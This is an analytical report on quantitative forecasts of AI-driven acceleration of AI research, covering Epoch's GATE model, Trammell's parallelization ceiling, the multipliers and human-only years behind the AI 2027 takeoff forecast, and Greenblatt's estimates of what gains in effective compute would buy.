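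For example, suppose research spending rises just enough to keep the underlying growth rate at its initial 70% a year. Without the limit, software would become 100 times as efficient in 6.6 years and 1,000 times as efficient in 9.9 years. With the limit, those gains would take about nine and 18 years.

Epoch calls the limit highly speculative and allows values from 50 to 100 million. Its arguments support different values. The human brain uses about 10^24 FLOP in the first 30 years of life, twelve orders of magnitude less than Davidson's estimate for training AGI. A rough calculation for image recognition suggests that software could improve by ten orders of magnitude. The default is closest to the value from a third argument, that software has improved by about four orders of magnitude since 2014 and will probably improve by another four. This is a reason to expect at least four more, but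 it gives little reason to think progress would stop there.

The limit means that much of the progress has to come from chips. Full automation is nearly eleven orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run at the start of the simulation. Software can supply four of these and extra thinking time 2.5, so more than four must come from more and better chips. The cost of expanding chip production therefore strongly affects how soon AI automates everything.

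### Broad automation or AI research first

In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two of the researchers who built the model, argued that most of AI's value will come from automating work across the economy and relatively little from automating research. Research and development accounts for only a modest part of past productivity growth, and much of the rest comes from investment in equipment and other capital. They also argued that research jobs require much more than abstract reasoning, so by the time AI can do everything researchers do, it should be able to do a large share of other work too. If they are right, AI's economic effects would be obvious well before it fully automated research.

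*GATE* can't settle the argument, since nearly all growth in the model comes from AI replacing labour, and general productivity stays constant. But its starting values illustrate why the direct value of AI research is small. In the model, the world spends about $5 billion a year on software research, out of total output of $110 trillion. Replacing all of that labour with AI would save less than 0.01% of world output.

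AI 2027 is compatible with Erdil and Barnett's claim about value, because its forecast requires a company to automate its own research early and use the results to build better AI, even if other uses would earn more in the meantime. The disagreement is about whether AI will be able to do AI research long before it can do most other jobs. If so, progress could accelerate inside a few companies while the wider economy changes little. AI research might be easier to automate because it is done almost entirely on computers and its results are often easy to measure. Erdil and Barnett's argument is strongest for laboratory sciences, where researchers also have to handle equipment and materials.

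Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw a related distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. AI could become much better at making algorithms more efficient without improving nearly as much at other valuable work. The feedback loop would then operate within AI research but have limited effects elsewhere. The loop could also stop if AI became good at making only some of the improvements that AI research needs.

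Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the loop is now. AI progress would keep accelerating, even with no growth in human labour or training compute, if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much AI engineers report that AI helps them, they estimate a productivity gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. The estimate is rough, and they note that the effect has been growing recently.

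Automating research and automating the wider economy can also reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines a technological loop, in which research fields help one another, with an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite in finite time. *GATE* has a similar economic loop, but its technological loop is far weaker because AI doesn't do the research.

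### A ceiling on useful research

Once AI can do everything, there are no more bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argued in July 2026 that another limit would remain, because only a certain number of researchers can make good use of the tools available at any given time.

He starts from a difference between research and production. A company that doubles all its inputs can build a second factory and make at least twice as much, but adding a second research team may not double research progress. If both teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery is worth almost nothing, because anyone can already use the first. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful parts, do them at the same time and combine the results.

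Trammell calls whatever lets more research happen in parallel "parallelization technology". In his robot factory example, a good simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once instead of waiting for each test on the real line. His example from AI research is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more computation at once.

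Useful research input is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the research input itself or the technology for using it in parallel:

U = min(R, P)

Here R is research input, as before, and P is the most that current tools can absorb. Under the parallelization penalty in standard models, extra copies always add something, but here they add nothing once R reaches P, until the tools improve.

Suppose automation suddenly raises research input a hundredfold, but the tools can support only ten times as much input as before. With a parallelization penalty of 0.6, research would speed up about fourfold (10^0.6), compared with about 16-fold (100^0.6) without that limit.

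The ceiling would make less difference in *GATE*, where a hundredfold increase in software spending already speeds up research only 1.9-fold. The ceiling matters most in forecasts where AI does the research and the number of copies grows very quickly.

Research has to use earlier results to decide what to try next, because it isn't feasible to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell illustrates this with a model of 10 trillion parameters. Even if each parameter could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, and storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light couldn't cross it in many times the age of the universe.

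He identifies two obstacles for more realistic research. The first is that some calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs side by side, but shortening each run takes faster chips or other technical advances. The second is that researchers have to coordinate. A million copies are useful only if they can find different things to work on, learn from one another's results and fit their work together.

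Higher serial speed eases the second obstacle in a way that extra copies can't, because copies that think faster can get through more rounds of planning and discussion in a day. But it doesn't shorten an experiment that takes a week on the available chips.

### Three possible outcomes

Whether AI research accelerates depends on how quickly its parallelization technology improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

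- If the technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, the ceiling doesn't hold research back, and the standard result is unchanged.
- If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, but takes longer to do so.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the rate of progress, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

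The law of motion for software from the first section gives an idea of how far apart these cases are. The following calculation is a simplified illustration and doesn't use Trammell's own equations. It replaces research input R with U and assumes that the ceiling is already holding research back. If R grows in proportion to S^α and the ceiling in proportion to S^π, the growth rate of software varies as S^(λπ−β). Progress accelerates only if λπ is larger than β. Since the returns to software research, r, equal λα/β, this is the same as

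π / α > 1 / r

The table uses the middle values of Davidson and Houlden's ranges (α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25), which give an r of 1.2. At that r, parallelization technology has to improve at more than 83% of the rate at which research input grows. If r were 3, it would have to improve at more than 33% of that rate.

| Growth of the ceiling compared with research input | Length of each software doubling compared with the last | Long-run result |
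|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | 97% | The pace doubles after 20 doublings of software |
| 90% | 99% | The pace doubles after 50 doublings |
| 83% | 100% | The pace stays the same |
| 75% | 102% | The pace halves after 40 doublings |

A small shortfall is enough to prevent an explosion when r is only slightly above 1. This weakens the usual argument from historical data, which is that automated research should accelerate if software has improved faster than the research input behind it. Eth and Davidson make this argument, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also addresses it. Trammell agrees that there will be no explosion on fixed hardware if software has improved more slowly than research input. But faster improvement in the past no longer proves that there will be one. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held progress back more than a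 shortage of ways to use them, so past growth is weak evidence about a limit that automation might reach for the first time.

In practice, though, the differences between the rows would take a long time to appear. The 20 doublings in the first row would improve software a hundred times more than *GATE* allows by default. Over the 10,000-fold improvement that *GATE* does allow, the pace of progress would rise by about 60% in the first row and 20% in the second, if nothing else slowed it down. That gap is much smaller than the one between the 16-fold and fourfold speed-ups in the earlier example. For the next few years of progress, the height of the ceiling when AI takes over research could matter more than how quickly it rises afterwards.

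### How high the ceiling might be

Automation could raise the limit on how many researchers can usefully work together. New human researchers need years of education and then time to learn about a project, while new copies of an AI system can start with the same parameters and information as existing ones and share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects that this could bring a large one-time increase in the limit, but he doesn't estimate its size. If research input grows fast enough, the copies could still reach the new limit, and they would then have to improve their methods of coordination before more copies could help. Improving those methods also requires research, which is subject to the same limits.

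Similarity makes copies easy to coordinate, but it is also a weakness. Trammell describes the lack of diversity in current models as a severe limitation. A hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones, by training copies differently or letting them learn from different experiences. It is unclear whether they can do so before research input reaches the ceiling.

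His argument also allows for progress through quality. Copies with better research taste could choose more useful experiments even if the number of copies stayed the same. Some growth models also suggest that technological development could be considerably faster because AI researchers are unlikely to leave and start competing companies. The ceiling is therefore a stronger objection to forecasts that convert every improvement into extra researchers than to those that model quality separately.

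No one has measured the ceiling for AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat each other's work or spend their time coordinating. Researchers could then give the agents better coordination tools and measure how much the maximum useful group size increases.

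A large group might make little extra progress because its members get in each other's way, or because the problem gets harder once they have solved the easy parts. The experiment has to separate these two effects. It could do this by comparing 100 agents working for one day with ten identical agents working for ten days on the same problem, with the same total computation. If the smaller group got further, the difference would be the progress lost by working in parallel.

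## The AI 2027 forecast and its three multipliers

Trammell's ceiling and the bottlenecks in *GATE* both limit the gains from adding AI researchers. In the takeoff forecast behind AI 2027, adding copies alone also achieves little. The forecast has separate multipliers for speed, number of copies and quality, so readers can see how much each contributes.

The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which has AI that can do all its coding by March 2027 and superintelligence by December. In the accompanying April 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland take the coding milestone as given and estimate how long it would take to reach superintelligence if the company never got more computing power for training. Their median is about a year. The forecast didn't generate the scenario's dates. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an AI safety podcast episode, Lifland said it influenced the spacing of the milestones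 but was mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the forecast in December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later.

### Four milestones

The forecast has four milestones. For each step between them, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the human-only years, which is how long the company's human researchers would need to reach the next milestone with the same chips and no help from AI. They then divide by the progress multiplier. If a step would take three human-only years and AI makes research five times faster, the step takes about seven months.

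| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research, as well as the best human researcher | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best human researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
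| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best human professional | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

The multiplier compares AI with people working at the same stage of progress. A multiplier of 2,000 doesn't mean software improves 2,000 times faster than it does today, because the easier improvements will be gone by then. Lifland told AXRP that the team had overlooked this in its original forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. The team had treated AI that doubles the speed of research as doubling the rate of software progress, even though each improvement was harder to find than the last.

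The superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher must meet the same requirements for speed and number of agents. With 5% of its compute, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, and each agent must finish tasks 30 times faster than the company's best person. An agent can consist of several copies, for example if it makes many attempts at a task and keeps the best. Time spent waiting for experiments doesn't count against its speed.

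After that, only the quality requirement rises, while those for speed and number stay the same. On a logarithmic scale, a superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the company's best researcher has to be twice that person's lead over the median researcher. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, the AI's work has to be worth 16 times the best researcher's. Artificial superintelligence has to be that far ahead at every cognitive task, with the gap measured across everyone in the profession instead of one company's staff.

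### From 200,000 copies to 50,000 agents

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the leading company to have computing power equal to about 10 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2027. They estimate that 5% of it could run the 200,000 copies at about 400 tokens a second. They count these copies as 50,000 agents, about 30 times the number of researchers they expect the company to employ, which implies around 1,700 human researchers.

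The compute forecast for AI 2027 equates 500 words a second with 50 times human thinking speed, which puts a person's speed at ten words a second. At about three-quarters of a word per token, the figure of 400 tokens a second is 300 words a second, or 30 times human thinking speed. But the milestones require AI to complete tasks 30 times as fast as a person, and combining several copies in one agent is supposed to make up the difference between thinking speed and task speed.

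The number of copies per agent is only a rough guess. With 200,000 copies and 50,000 agents, the ratio is four to one, but in a note to the scenario Kokotajlo and Lifland put it at roughly eight to one, which would leave only 25,000 agents. The difference has little effect on the forecast. They estimate that 30 times as many workers make research three times faster, and if the gain follows a power law, 15 times as many would make it 2.4 times faster.

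The compute forecast also uses somewhat different numbers, projecting 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 tokens a second by the end of the year. Together, the early-2027 copies would produce nearly as much text per second as 200,000 copies at 400 tokens a second.

### Why perfect coding gives only a fivefold speed-up

In AI 2027, the company first runs these 50,000 agents when it has a superhuman coder. They can do roughly 900 times as much coding as its human staff, yet they make algorithmic progress only about four times faster. Overall AI progress merely doubles, since about half of it comes from larger amounts of training compute. (The takeoff forecast uses a multiplier of five for the same milestone.)

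The gain is small because coding is only part of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide research into selecting experiments and implementing them. A superhuman coder might speed up coding about 100-fold, but people still have to choose experiments and interpret the results, and the experiments take just as long to run.

They then estimate how much fast coding would help the company get more out of its chips:

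- Concentrating chips on the best project makes research 1.5 to 3 times faster. Today, a team that got all of a company's chips instead of a fifth might work only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would often sit idle while it wrote code. With almost instant coding, it could work nearly five times faster.
- Running smaller experiments gives another factor of 1.2 to 2.
- Catching bugs in advance and stopping failed experiments early also gives 1.2 to 2.
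- More elaborate experiments, which test several things at once, give 1.1 to 1.5.
- Copies of one model share the same blind spots, which multiplies the total by 0.8 to 1.

Together these make research 5.8 times faster, which the forecast rounds down to five. All the ranges are guesses. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* objects that engineers spend much of their time on work other than coding, so AI would have to automate well over 80% of AI research to make it five times faster, unless it also improved the choice of experiments. This is a version of the argument from Amdahl's law that the parts of a process that stay slow limit the speed of the whole.

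### How speed, copies and quality make 25

A superhuman AI researcher also selects the experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate its multiplier in three ways. In the most informative one, they start with the company's existing staff and add one advantage at a time.

| Change | Effect on research speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster | 7 | Two informal polls |
| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 (1.5 to 6) | Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess |
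| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 (1.25 to 5) | A survey of eight researchers |
| Everyone is a copy of one model | about 0.5 (0.25 to 0.95) | Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess |
| Total | 26 (8 to 139) | |

**Speed.** Researchers who work 30 times faster on the same chips have a thirtieth as much compute per hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers on Slack how much slower their research would be with a tenth of their compute. The answers ranged from 20% to 100% of their current speed, with a median of 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the median to 40% because frontier AI research probably needs more compute than the six researchers' work. They then extrapolated from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth and got 22% of the current speed. Multiplying this by 30 gives an overall speedup of 6.6, or about 7.

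The extrapolation contains a small error. The formula, 0.4^(log 30 / log 10), gives 26%, so the speed-up should be nearly 8. The adjustment from 60% to 40% matters more than this error, since using 60% would give a speed-up of 14.

They also asked how fast research would go with ten times as much compute. The Slack group's median answer was 1.18 times as fast. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, about a quarter expected a gain of less than 20%, and a little over a third expected their speed to more than double. The median was between 1.2 and 2 times as fast, closer to 2. If the relationship were the same in both directions, a researcher who slows to 40% of their speed with a tenth of the compute would go 2.5 times as fast with ten times as much. The polls therefore suggest that compute matters less than Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, although losing compute could easily hurt more than gaining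 it helps.

Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree about whether to adjust the speed multiplier further for working hours. AI systems don't sleep or take breaks, so an AI researcher that works 30 times faster than a person might get through 60 or 100 times as much work in a week. Lifland would therefore raise the multiplier from 7 to about 10. Kokotajlo would keep it at 7, because longer hours are less valuable than faster thinking and the poll only covered a tenfold cut in compute.

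**Copies.** Kokotajlo and Lifland reached the factor of 3 for having 30 times as many workers by listing what the extra workers could do when compute is scarce. These workers could watch every experiment and stop it once another would be more useful, think much longer about each design and its results, and work on theory or other research that needs few chips. No survey supports the estimate.

**Quality.** Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median one. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed four. Because a real company already has some excellent researchers, they assume that raising everyone to the top level would give only half of this gain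 on a logarithmic scale, which is a speedup of 2.5 times (the square root of 6.25).

**Diversity.** Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the loss of variety among copies of one model cuts the speed of research roughly in half.

Speed therefore contributes more than copies or the first improvement in quality. Together, speed and copies make research 21 times faster, while Davidson and Houlden calculate about 15 times for the same increases. In both forecasts, an increase in speed is roughly twice as valuable as the same increase in the number of copies.

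### Interviews with five researchers

A second estimate covers speed and copies together. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each person at their company, each with the same abilities as that person but working 30 times as fast. The company would have extra compute to run the copies, while its compute for training and experiments would keep growing at its recent rate.

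The researchers estimated how much faster one of their past projects would have gone. They also estimated how long it would take to make what would normally be several years of progress in AI capabilities.

| Researcher | Past project | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times faster | 3 years of progress in 2 years; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times faster | 5 years in 18 months |
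| 3 | 8 to 11 times faster, possibly much more | 60 years in 3 |
| 4 | 10 times faster | 3 years in about 4 months; 10 in 3 or 4 years |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1 or 2 |

Forethought summarises the result as progress 2 to 20 times faster. Most of the researchers said the main limit was the time needed to run experiments. The fourth researcher expected the speed-up to shrink from tenfold over the first three years of progress to about threefold over ten years, while the first and fifth expected it to grow.

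Kokotajlo and Lifland take the average on a logarithmic scale, which is about 5. They double it because the question was about all AI progress, half of which comes from training compute that the copies don't speed up. They then multiply by 2.5 because a superhuman AI researcher is as good as the best person, rather than a copy of each employee. The result is about 24, with a 90% range of 5 to 112.

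This is very close to the 26 from the step-by-step estimate, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both calculations use the 2.5 from the same eight-person survey. The interview version also has no deduction for lost diversity. The five researchers imagined copies as varied as the original staff, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland expect superhuman AI researchers to be mostly copies of each other. Applying the deduction from the step-by-step estimate would cut the 24 to about 12.

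The average also depends heavily on the third researcher, who expected 60 years of progress in three. Without that researcher, the average falls from about 5 to 3.6, and the multiplier falls from 24 to about 18. Forethought found the interviewees through its authors' professional networks and considers them most representative of people who expect fairly rapid progress over the next decade.

### The estimate of 417

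Kokotajlo and Lifland also extended the method they used for the superhuman coder. They started with the coder's fivefold speed-up and added gains from better use of chips, better experiments and better research taste. They counted taste twice, with a factor of 2 to 8 from having more researchers think about each decision and a factor of 1.5 to 5 from having better researchers. The result was a 417-fold speed-up, with a 90% range of 130 to 1,900.

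They set this estimate aside because it "feels too high". The interviews give a better reason to distrust it. The interviewers also asked about separate gains, such as avoiding all bugs or allocating resources better. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied each researcher's answers, the average speed-up was 14, but the same researchers' direct estimates averaged about 5. The separate gains probably overlap. For example, stopping a bad experiment early saves less compute if AI has already made bad experiments rare.

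The individual gains were also very uncertain. Estimates of how much faster experiments would go without bugs ranged from 5% to five times. One researcher expected better allocation of people and chips to bring a 5% improvement, while another thought it might make projects go 10 to 100 times faster.

If the method gives a number about 17 times too high for the superhuman AI researcher, it may also give one that is too high for the superhuman coder, whose multiplier of 5 depends on it entirely. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge this, but point out that they left out any help from the coder in choosing experiments, which would raise the multiplier.

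### From 25 to 2,000 through quality alone

After the superhuman AI researcher, the multiplier rises another 80-fold, entirely because of higher quality. Kokotajlo and Lifland again use their survey of eight researchers, which also covered research taste separately from engineering skill. According to the survey, a company of the best researchers would make progress 3.25 times faster than a company of median ones if the two differed only in taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the figure for taste alone because they expect engineering to be so abundant by then that better engineers would add little.

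A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human. Each step multiplies progress by 3.25, so two steps multiply it by about 10 and raise the multiplier from 25 to 250. The distance from there to artificial superintelligence is about 1.25 times the size of those two steps combined, which would multiply progress by a further 10^1.25, or about 18. AI 2027 lowers this factor to 8 because improvements should become harder to find, which gives a multiplier of 2,000.

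The forecast leaves out further growth in speed and number of copies, though AI 2027 expects both. Its compute forecast has the company running about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed once it has made AI much cheaper to run. Including this growth would make little difference. By the same rule that turned a thirtyfold speed into a factor of 7, going from 30 to 50 times human speed would raise the multiplier by only about a third.

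Everything above 25 therefore depends on research taste continuing to improve far beyond the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the best people at choosing experiments. They argue that the gap between median and excellent researchers is already large and shows no sign of narrowing at the top. They add that a population a thousand or a million times larger would probably include someone about ten times better than today's best, and that AI designs could differ greatly from the human brain. They call this highly speculative.

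One researcher in Forethought's interviews disagreed, arguing that many people are already excellent at choosing experiments and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone can get. Another researcher thought that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, so AI could gain a lot by finding them more often. An estimate from eight people about differences within their own companies can't settle this, because none of them has worked with a researcher better than the best human.

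Second Thoughts gives an example of what such a multiplier might require. AI could make research 2,500 times faster by choosing experiments that are ten times as informative, learning five times as much from each, avoiding bugs that would have ruined half of them, and using 1/25 as much compute per experiment. Better taste would explain the first two gains, which together make research 50 times faster. The forecast requires a larger gain from taste, which has to supply the whole rise from 25 to 2,000, a factor of 80, as well as part of the 25.

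### From multipliers to months

The remaining calculation converts human-only years into calendar time. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the multiplier rises exponentially between milestones, so it climbs from 25 to 250 as the company approaches the superintelligent AI researcher, rather than all at once when that milestone is reached.

Let H be the human-only years between two milestones, m1 the multiplier at the start and m2 the multiplier at the end. After the company has made x human-only years of progress, the multiplier is

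m = m1 × (m2 / m1)^(x/H)

Each small step of progress takes 1/m as long as it would take people. Adding up all the steps from x = 0 to x = H gives the calendar time, T:

T = H × (1/m1 − 1/m2) / ln(m2/m1)

Going from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher takes 19 human-only years, while the multiplier rises from 25 to 250:

T = 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln(10) = 0.30 years

Going on to artificial superintelligence takes 95 human-only years, while the multiplier rises from 250 to 2,000:

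T = 95 × (1/250 − 1/2,000) / ln(8) = 0.16 years

The last step would take people five times as long as the one before, but it takes AI about half as long. The two steps together take 0.46 years, or five and a half months. Both results match the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. For the earlier step, from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, the formula gives 0.40 years. The simulation gives 0.3 years, partly because it includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder can already do everything else in AI research.

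These medians don't add up exactly to the median dates in the forecast, because each step has a small chance of taking far longer. The 80% range for the date of artificial superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

### Removing one assumption at a time

The table below uses the same formula to show how much each assumption shortens the forecast. It is this report's simplified calculation from the forecast's medians, not Kokotajlo and Lifland's. It starts from the superhuman AI researcher because the fivefold gain from coding doesn't divide neatly into speed, copies and quality.

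| Change to the forecast | To superintelligent AI researcher | From there to artificial superintelligence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 years | 0.16 years | 0.46 years |
| No gain from extra copies | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| No gain from speed | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Quality stops raising the multiplier at 25 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| No gain from speed or copies | 6.2 | 3.4 | 9.6 |
| No gain from quality at any stage | 1.9 | 9.5 | 11.4 |

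Removing the copies divides every multiplier by 3, so everything takes three times as long. Removing the speed makes everything take seven times as long. In the fourth row, AI still gets better and reaches both milestones, but the improvements don't make research faster, so the work that would take humans alone 114 years proceeds at a constant 25 times human speed. In the last row, AI researchers are also no better than the company's current staff, which removes the earlier factor of 2.5 and leaves a multiplier of 10.

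The number of copies matters least. Without extra copies, AI would still go from matching the best researcher to superintelligence in less than a year and a half. Quality beyond the human level has the largest effect on the total time, but nearly all of that effect comes in the last step. Speed matters more for how soon AI becomes far better than people at AI research itself. That takes about two years without the added speed, compared with nine months if quality stops raising the multiplier.

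Speed and copies together also matter about as much as all the gains from quality. With neither, the superhuman AI researcher would have a multiplier of only about 1.2, and takeoff would start at nearly the pace of human research. Speed and copies provide most of the initial acceleration, and better quality then increases it.

### What the human-only years measure

The human-only years, which the removal test leaves unchanged, are also a claim about quality. They reflect how much AI has to improve to get from one milestone to the next and how hard those improvements are to find. Speed and copies only determine how quickly AI makes those improvements. If the human-only years doubled, every total in the table would double.

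Lifland told AXRP that these estimates are probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know even how to ask about them. Kokotajlo supplied some of the numbers, and Lifland extrapolated from them to the later milestones.

Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four cases for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher. They give a 15% chance that the coder already has the missing skills and a 25% chance that it only needs new training tasks, which would take people about two years to build. The other two cases get 30% each, and they guess about five years for either one. In the first, the new training needs much more compute, so people would have to make the algorithms more efficient before doing it. In the second, there is a scientific obstacle, such as getting AI to learn from far less data. They expect years and not decades because AI research has overcome similar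 obstacles before. Their example is the decade or so of progress from AlphaGo, which learned to play Go, to EfficientZero, which learns games from much less data.

The 19 years for the next step come from extrapolating progress within the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it takes ten years of research, at the 2025 pace, to reach AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to match its best. Cumulative research therefore has to grow by half, from 10 years to 15. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best person, so cumulative research has to grow by half twice more:

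15 × 1.5² = 33.75 years

Subtracting the 15 years already done leaves about 19. A small change in the assumptions has a large effect. If matching the best researcher took ten years instead of five, cumulative research would have to double twice, from 20 years to 80. That would take 60 human-only years and raise the calendar time from 0.30 years to 0.94.

The 19 years also imply very high returns to software research. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat the gap between the median and best researcher as roughly a fivefold difference in progress. Getting that difference from only 50% more cumulative research requires an r of about 4, compared with 1.2 at the middle of Davidson and Houlden's ranges. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend the higher value by arguing that most estimates of r measure how much less compute newer algorithms need to match older AI, and so could miss abilities that older algorithms would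 never have reached with any realistic amount of compute.

With the same fivefold gap and an r of 1.2, people would need about 28 years to get from the median researcher to the best. The next step would take about 520 human-only years instead of 19, and about eight calendar years instead of four months. This change alone delays the superintelligent AI researcher more than removing both speed and copies does.

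Kokotajlo and Lifland also commissioned estimates from professional forecasters at FutureSearch. Three of them estimated the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, assuming that the superhuman researcher arrived in 2027. Their combined median was only 11.5 human-only years, but they expected the step to take a full calendar year. This implies that AI would make research about 12 times faster on average during the step, compared with about 64 times in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast.

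The simulation includes uncertainty about the human-only years but uses fixed multipliers, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list as a limitation. Its range is still very wide. For the step with a median of 19 human-only years, the 80% range is 2.3 to 380. With the multipliers unchanged, 2.3 human-only years would take about two weeks of calendar time and 380 would take about six years. For the final step to artificial superintelligence, the range is 2.4 to a million human-only years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high, but that progress from software alone could conceivably slow dramatically before AI reaches superintelligence.

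## Greenblatt's estimate of what more effective compute buys

Ryan Greenblatt measures progress in effective compute, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the distance to superintelligence in years of human research. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, published by Redwood Research in June 2025, he asks what a given amount of effective compute would achieve once AI has fully automated AI research. By full automation he means that a company could remove all but five or ten of the people doing the research and progress would slow by less than 5%.

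He estimates that each tenfold gain in effective compute from better algorithms would then buy all of the following at once:

- three times as many copies
- 1.25 times the speed
- a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals, or about 1.2 standard deviations of skill.

Going from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 50th-best is a 20-fold improvement in rank. Standard deviations measure skill relative to how much people in a profession differ from one another. If skill follows a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the median is better than 84% of the profession.

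Developers could choose a different mix. Greenblatt expects them to want some extra copies even if they care most about intelligence, because some work benefits more from parallel effort. A company that wants to train several generations of models in a year must also keep its training runs short, which favours smaller, faster models. But his evidence covers only the gain in skill, and the rates for copies and speed are guesses.

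### Six orders of magnitude

Greenblatt's example uses a gain of six orders of magnitude in effective compute, his median estimate for the first year after full automation. He guesses that a company would start that year with 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher.

| | At full automation | Change over six orders of magnitude | Result | Greenblatt's rounded result |
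|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 3^6 = 729 times | 15 million | 20 million |
| Speed | 50 times human | 1.25^6 = 3.8 times | 190 times human | 200 times human |
| Work done, in human researchers | 1 million | 2,800 times | 2.8 billion | 4 billion |
| Skill, by rank | 10th best | 20^6 = 64 million times | Best of 6 million Earths | Best of 10 million Earths |
| Skill, in standard deviations | 0.5 below the best person | 1.2 × 6 = 7.2 more | 6.7 above the best person | About 6 above the human range |

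A millionfold gain in effective compute therefore increases labour only a few thousandfold, and the rest of the gain goes into skill. The starting point is close to AI 2027's, since 50,000 agents working 30 times faster than people would do the work of 1.5 million people.

### What the fiftyfold speed includes

Greenblatt attributes only a factor of 5 to the copies working faster. He includes a factor of 3 because they can work all hours without getting tired, a factor of 2 for better coordination, and another factor of 2 for flexible use of compute, such as giving easier steps to a cheaper, faster model. These multiply to 60, which he lowers to 50 partly because he worries that he is overestimating.

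Greenblatt's figure of 50 isn't comparable with AI 2027's thirtyfold speed because only Greenblatt's includes longer working hours. Without them, it falls to about 17. The figure also includes better coordination, which helps copies work together but doesn't help any one copy finish a sequence of steps sooner. In a model with a parallelization penalty, it would make more sense to count better coordination as a reduction in that penalty.

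The same applies to the end-of-year speed of 200. If the other three factors don't change, direct speed rises from 5 to about 19 times human speed.

### Why rank and standard deviations diverge

On a bell curve, each further standard deviation above the mean cuts the share of people who reach that level by a larger factor than the last. The table shows this for Greenblatt's example of a profession with 2 million members.

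| Standard deviations above the median | Rank | Improvement in rank over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | – |
| 1 | 317,000 | 3 times |
| 2 | 45,500 | 7 times |
| 3 | 2,700 | 17 times |
| 4 | 63 | 43 times |
| 5 | Best of about 2 Earths | 110 times |
| 6 | Best of about 500 Earths | 290 times |
| 7 | Best of about 400,000 Earths | 770 times |

Greenblatt's two rates, a 20-fold gain in rank and a gain of 1.2 standard deviations, roughly match at about 1.5 standard deviations above the median, where he places the median employee of an AI company. From there, a gain of 1.2 standard deviations improves rank about 19-fold, but for someone already among the ten best in the world, it improves rank more than 500-fold. So AI ends the year about 2.4 standard deviations above the best person if it keeps gaining 20-fold in rank, and 6.7 above if it keeps gaining 1.2 standard deviations.

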